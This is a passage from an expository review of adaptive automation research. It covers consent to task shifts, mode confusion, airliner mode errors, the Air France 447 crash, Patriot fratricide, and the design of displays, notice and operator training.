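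Average scores on the radio task were much higher under voluntary shifts (62 and 77) than under forced ones (48 and 41). This may reflect which task the aviators chose to automate more than their own skill. The automation could score about 80% on the radio, so aviators who were free to hand that task over could raise their score by doing so. Such a choice would be an advantage of consent, because it lets operators keep the tasks they do well, but it would not mean that they were more aware of what was happening on the radio.

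The automation also appears to have been on for an average of only 6% to 15% of the time, depending on which of the four conditions was tested. The aviators had little opportunity to lose track of a task, so the study provides little evidence about consent after a long period of automation, when operators may be most reluctant to take a task back.

The trigger was also better informed than a real one could be, because the software had access to the script. Real systems would propose more shifts at the wrong time. This could make consent more useful than it was here, since operators could decline the mistaken proposals, or more burdensome, since they would have to consider every proposal.

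Aviators in the forced condition could neither approve a shift beforehand nor undo it afterwards, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage of consent would remain if operators could immediately reverse a forced shift. Vogl and colleagues recommend that when a system forces a shift, it should explain why and give the operator a quick way to regain control.

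## How unrequested shifts cause mode confusion

An operator can reverse a forced shift only after noticing it. Until then, they keep working as if the old division of tasks still applied, and what goes wrong depends on whether the task moved to the operator or to the automation.

Suppose the person in the cockpit simulation is busy with the joystick and misses the message that the system has taken over the fuel pumps. A minute later they see a low tank and switch on a pump, but the computer is already filling that tank from another one, so the tank overfills. If the computer then switches off the person's pump, the person may think the pump has failed. When the person is less busy, the system hands the pumps back, and if they miss this message too, nobody is managing the fuel.

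| Who has the task | Who the operator thinks has it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Operator | Both act, duplicating or opposing each other |
| Operator | Computer | Nobody acts |

Failing to notice that the computer has returned a task is usually more dangerous than failing to notice that it has taken one over. An operator who is competing with the computer soon finds that the controls do not have the expected effect, but nothing alerts the operator to a neglected task until something goes wrong.

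An operator can also notice a shift without knowing the reason for it. If the system took over the meters because the operator was overloaded, it will return them when the work eases, but if a pump failure caused the shift, it will return them when the pump restarts. An operator who guesses the wrong reason will expect the meters back at the wrong time.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warn that operators may act as though one division of tasks is in effect when another is. They draw on work by Silva and Hansman, who studied the mode errors of airline crews and distinguished three ways in which belief and reality come apart:

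- The automation changes, but the operator's belief does not.
- The automation does not change, but the operator believes it has.
- The automation changes in one way, and the operator believes it has changed in another.

In the last case, a single shift can cause two errors. If the system takes over fuel management but the operator thinks it took over monitoring the meters, both manage the fuel and neither monitors the meters.

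Silva and Hansman recommend conspicuous feedback for operators who may miss a change, and training and cross-checks for operators who may imagine one. An alert that sounds at each shift cannot correct an imagined shift, because no shift has occurred to trigger it. The operator needs a display that always shows whether the human or the automation has each task.

### Sixteen ways to divide four tasks

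If each of *n* tasks can be either manual or automated, there are 2ⁿ possible allocations. The four tasks in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (tracking, meters, fuel and radio) therefore have 2⁴ = 16 allocations. From each of these, the system can switch any one of the four tasks, which makes 64 possible shifts. A fifth task would raise the number of allocations to 32 and the number of shifts to 160. If each of the four tasks had three levels of automation instead of two, there would be 3⁴ = 81 allocations.

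An operator who knows whether each of the four tasks is manual or automated can identify the current allocation without memorising all sixteen, but they have to be right about every task. If they have a 95% chance of being right about each task, and the errors are independent, they have about a 90% chance of being right about two tasks and an 81% chance of being right about all four.

Frequent shifts make it harder for an operator to keep track of which tasks are automated. An operator who notices 90% of shifts has only a 35% chance of noticing ten in a row. The operator corrects some of the resulting errors by looking at the task or noticing its next shift, but others last until the neglected task causes trouble.

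Each allocation also calls for a different way of working. An operator who manages the fuel while the automation handles the meters should check the tanks often and the meters occasionally. If both tasks shift, the operator should do the reverse. An operator may know which tasks are theirs and still look in the wrong places out of habit.

### Mode changes that airline pilots did not command

The best-known evidence on missed changes comes from airliners. A flight management system, the computer that helps the crew navigate and guide the aircraft, has many modes, and some mode changes happen without a crew command at that moment. For example, an autopilot climbing to a selected altitude switches by itself to holding that altitude on arrival. Older accounts of mode error describe a person who chooses a mode, forgets which one it is and then acts wrongly. When the machine can change modes by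 itself, the person also has to keep track of changes they did not make.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, combined an account of pilots' operational experience with flight management systems and an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and followed what it was doing. They argued that researchers had to revise the concept of mode error for increasingly automated work. They also warned against relying on simple laboratory tasks, because some difficulties appear only when experienced people work in realistic conditions.

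In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. Mode errors and "automation surprises" still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the aircraft's systems acted more independently and were more closely linked, so a change in one could affect others. In their view, such errors are a symptom of poor coordination between people and machines, not simply a failing of pilots.

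This research shows that professionals can lose track of automation they use every day, so student volunteers are probably not the only people who would lose track of an adaptive system. It does not show how often professionals would do so. An airliner has more modes than most experimental adaptive systems, and the effects of those modes are harder to see than a computer taking over four meters. But an airliner's mode changes follow from the flight plan and the state of the aircraft, which pilots can look up. When a system responds to brain activity, the operator cannot observe the reasons for its shifts, so they may be harder to anticipate.

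### The objection of Billings and Woods

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher on human-centred automation, and David Woods applied such concerns to adaptive automation in 1994. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) quotes their argument that automation designed around technology had tended to reduce people's involvement in their work and so impair their awareness, which is dangerous in high-risk systems. They argued that adaptive automation could go further and become "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to be responsible for the safety of a flight.

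The objection is that if a system has the authority to take a task from a pilot, the pilot may be held responsible for actions they neither chose nor knew about. Billings's wider principles for automation also require that the operator stay informed and that the automation be predictable. Both are harder to achieve when the operator's state triggers the shift.

Proponents reply that adaptive automation can remedy the loss of involvement Billings and Woods describe, because pilots keep doing a task whenever they can manage it. The monitoring experiments of the 1990s gave this reply some support. But a pilot who is more involved can still be wrong, for a few seconds at a time, about which tasks they are responsible for.

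Prinzel offers a different defence, arguing that automation will continue to develop whether or not human factors researchers approve, so they should study adaptive systems before these come into wide use. This is a good reason to do research, but it does not show that the systems are safe. Prinzel also concedes much of the objection, acknowledging that pilots of existing aircraft already ask "what's it doing now?" and that adaptive automation may make them ask it more often.

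The NASA project that Prinzel describes therefore recommended that adaptive automation take over only when safety would otherwise be at risk, as in a prototype F-16 system that prevents collisions with the ground. At other times, pilots would rely on training and on aids that leave them in control. This recommendation largely follows Billings and Woods's view of authority, except in emergencies, where Inagaki's analysis of aborted takeoffs also supports machine action.

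Authority and awareness need separate solutions. A clear announcement can make a pilot aware of every forced shift without giving the pilot any say in it. Requiring consent meets the objection about authority more fully than it prevents confusion, because a pilot can approve a shift, become distracted and forget it.

### Air France 447

In the crash of Air France flight 447, automation returned control to the pilots without a request. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected.

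The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", which changed how they responded to the pilots. The switch removed normal law's protection against raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose much of their lift.

The pilot flying said within seconds that he had the controls, and the other pilot soon mentioned the alternate law. The pilot flying then made mostly nose-up inputs. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

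In this accident, an event triggered the loss of automation. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings had become unreliable, not because it was adapting to a crew that seemed to have too little to do. A system designed to relieve overload would have tried to give the crew more help, although the faulty readings would have limited what it could do. The accident therefore cannot show that workload-based or brain-based triggers are dangerous.

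It does show that knowing who has a task may not be enough. The pilots noticed that the autopilot was off and agreed who was flying, but they had difficulty understanding the state of the aircraft and how it would respond to their inputs. It is impossible to establish from the recordings whether the pilot flying had fully taken in the loss of stall protection. An adaptive system that returns only part of a task could create a similar difficulty if the operator knows that the task is theirs but not which safeguards came back with it.

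Control also passed between the two pilots without a proper handover. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot who had been monitoring took priority for his sidestick, the small lever used to fly the aircraft. The other pilot took it back almost immediately without announcing it. If two trained people sitting side by side can fail to make clear who has control, a message on a screen may easily fail to make it clear as well.

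### Errors just after a shift

Researchers have seldom tested for mode confusion directly, which would mean measuring what operators do in the seconds after a shift, how long they take to notice it, and whether they know which tasks the automation is handling. O'Hara and Higgins describe about two dozen experiments on normal operation with adaptive or varying automation, and they list awareness of the current configuration as a measure in only one. In many studies of situation awareness, they could not tell whether the questions concerned the overall system, the automation or both. None of the experiments they describe reports how long operators took to notice a shift.

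The one exception, a study by Li and colleagues, had students move a simulated robot arm to set positions. The system could help them avoid collisions and steer along a path. In one version, both the operator and a performance trigger could change the amount of help, and the operator could override the system's changes. Participants performed better and had a lower workload with this version than with the alternatives. But when they compared the two kinds of trigger, they preferred to make the changes themselves, partly because unexpected changes based on their performance had occasionally confused them. Participants reported this confusion themselves, and the review gives no separate result for what they knew about the configuration.

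A few experiments examined the disruption caused by a shift. In one, Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi had students play Tetris, a video game in which players turn and place falling blocks. An automated aid showed where the current block would land, and on some trials it came on or went off on a schedule. Both changes disrupted players' ability to mentally rotate the blocks. On difficult games, players did better when the aid came on than when it went off, and on easy games the reverse was true.

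This disruption may occur simply because people need time to change how they work. Mode confusion probably does not explain it, because the aid was plainly visible whenever it was on. Parasuraman and colleagues anticipated such a disruption in 1992, using psychologist Tim Shallice's theory that learned routines control familiar actions. After a long period of automation, a person may need a moment to retrieve the routine for doing several tasks together. If the system switches too rapidly, they may never settle into a routine.

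Shifts can also distract people at a bad time. In a study by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, students supervised a robotic vehicle while watching for threats and changes on a map. More automation helped at every level of demand, but switching between levels of automation harmed performance when demand was high. The researchers thought the changes distracted people who were already very busy, which is when a workload trigger would shift control.

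Montgomery counted accidental responses to gauges that the computer was running, which comes closer to measuring operators' confusion about which tasks were automated. Aviators in the Army study were asked which tasks had been automated, but the study did not measure how long they took to notice a change. According to Prinzel's summary, operators in some experiments on adaptive automation, including the one by Scallen and colleagues with short cycles, had more difficulty returning to manual work and experienced more automation surprises.

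The scheduled experiments averaged performance over ten minutes, which could have hidden a brief drop after every return. A missed shift that happens only occasionally is even less likely to show up in such averages. Suppose an operator normally catches 85% of meter faults, but after one return in ten, they fail to notice for 30 seconds that the meters are theirs and catch no faults in that time. With one return in each ten-minute block, their average over many blocks would be 84.6%, and few experiments could detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Their average over only the first 30 seconds after each return would be 76.5%, a drop that would be much easier to detect.

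Asking operators whether they or the computer control each task would be more direct, but the question might change the result. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, note an unresolved concern that people who expect questions during a simulation may behave differently. An operator who has to report every few minutes who is managing the fuel will start checking. Researchers could avoid this by measuring actions instead, such as attempts to control a task the computer already has and the delay before the first correct action on a returned task. They could also save questions for the end of a session.

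### Giving notice and showing who has control

Guidelines for adaptive systems recommend announcing shifts in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, which O'Hara and Higgins reproduce, advises notifying operators of a change early enough for them to override it, explaining what triggered it, and confirming it once it has happened. A US aviation standard advises against starting adaptive automation unexpectedly. These recommendations are sensible, but they are based mainly on reasoning rather than on experiments that compared shifts with and without notice.

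Notice helps only if the operator has time to act on it. The US Army's Patriot missile system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the operator rejects its decision within about 15 seconds. Cummings and colleagues consider this too short to deal with false targets and to check whether an aircraft is friendly. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and the Army later acknowledged that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. Patriot is not adaptive, since it does not choose its mode based on the operator's state, but its crews could know it was in automatic mode and still be unable to judge what it was about to do.

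An adaptive system often has more time. Taylor and colleagues suggest a slight delay before each change so the system can confirm that high demand will last. Designers could also use this delay to warn the operator, so it would limit both needless switching and surprise. But each warning interrupts the operator. Maere and colleagues found that prompts added to workload when they came too quickly and left people without information they needed when they came too rarely. Letting people control the rate helped.

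If a display always shows who has each task, the operator does not have to notice a message at the right moment. NASA's standard for spacecraft requires such a display, and O'Hara and Higgins describe one from an experimental assistant for helicopter pilots. The assistant's designers, Miller and Funk, had found that crews spent about a third of their time talking about plans, responsibilities and the situation. Their display showed the system's estimates of the current mission phase and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the system. The crew could correct wrong estimates.

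Eight pilots flew realistic missions in a simulator, half of them with the display. Most rated it highly, and they reported lower workload with it, though they did not think they performed better overall. These opinions suggest that pilots will accept such a display, but the study did not show that it helped them notice changes.

Everyone in a crew needs to see the sign that control has shifted, because if one pilot accepts a shift, the other may not know about it. Airliners had this problem before adaptive automation, since one pilot often cannot easily see what the other is entering into the flight management computer. A display next to each task's controls would probably work better than a status panel at the edge of the screen, because an operator about to use the fuel controls already has to look at them.

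### Fewer allocations or better-matched help

Endsley advises designers to avoid adding modes, but adaptive automation adds them, since every new division of tasks is another mode the operator must track. O'Hara and Higgins report that studies of flight management systems point to the same danger, but that nobody has established how many configurations an operator can manage.

A designer can follow much of this advice and still keep an adaptive system. In the cockpit simulation, the system might use only three of the sixteen allocations: everything by hand, the meters automated, and the meters and fuel automated. It would move through them in that order to add help and in reverse to remove it, one step at a time. This reduces the number of possible shifts from 64 to four, so an operator who notices a change can easily work out what it was. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly called for explicit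 roles and rules of conduct that would let pilots anticipate each shift.

A fixed order also means the system will sometimes take over the wrong task. If an operator is struggling with the radio, automating the meters may not help much. Taylor and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch with students who drove a simulated ground vehicle, looked for threats and watched a map for changes. The students performed better with adaptive automation than with static automation when it supported the kind of thinking the tasks required. Automation that didn't support that thinking was much less effective and sometimes increased workload.

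In some experiments, operators performed better with more control options, but they made the changes themselves. Shaw and colleagues had students control three drones. The students performed best when they could choose between manual control, partial automation and nearly full automation, and less well without the last option. That option was also the most automated, so the benefit may have come from having more automation available rather than more choice. In another study, people did better with the "Playbook", a system in which an operator assigns work to vehicles by calling predefined plans, than with an interface that offered a single level of control, though the benefit shrank as they controlled more vehicles.

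An operator who calls a plan already knows what is about to change, so these results do not show that people could follow as many changes made by the system. A reasonable number of allocations for an adaptable system may be too many for an adaptive one. For system-initiated shifts, designers have good reason to start with a few allocations for the most common kinds of overload and to add others only if testing shows that operators can tell them apart.

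### Practising shifts

Even with clear displays, an operator who does not look at them can imagine a shift of control, so training also matters. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues found almost no research comparing ways to train people to use adaptive systems. They thought pilots would need different skills for adaptive systems than for fixed automation.

Experience with several levels of automation seems to help operators. Ryser trained operators on a simulated chemical plant, some mainly with manual control, some with high automation and some with a level that varied between trials. The last group understood the automation's role better than the others. However, the level did not change during a trial, so they did not practise noticing shifts.

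Another approach is to train pilots to recognise and manage their own inattention. Prinzel reports that, in a NASA study of adaptive automation, pilots with this training were more aware of the situation, performed better and had lower workload than pilots without it. This supports training alongside adaptive automation, but the benefit may have come from better attention in general rather than fewer mistakes about whether the pilot or the automation was handling a task.

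The pace of practice may also matter. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment by Mané, Adams and Donchin with Space Fortress, a demanding video game. People who practised important parts of the game separately learned it better than people who started with a slow version that gradually sped up, and skills from the slow version transferred poorly to the fast one. By analogy, operators might first practise taking back a single task, including checking what the computer was doing with it, and then practise shifts at full speed while busy with other work, because a slow demonstration of the displays would not prepare them for a shift during a pump failure.
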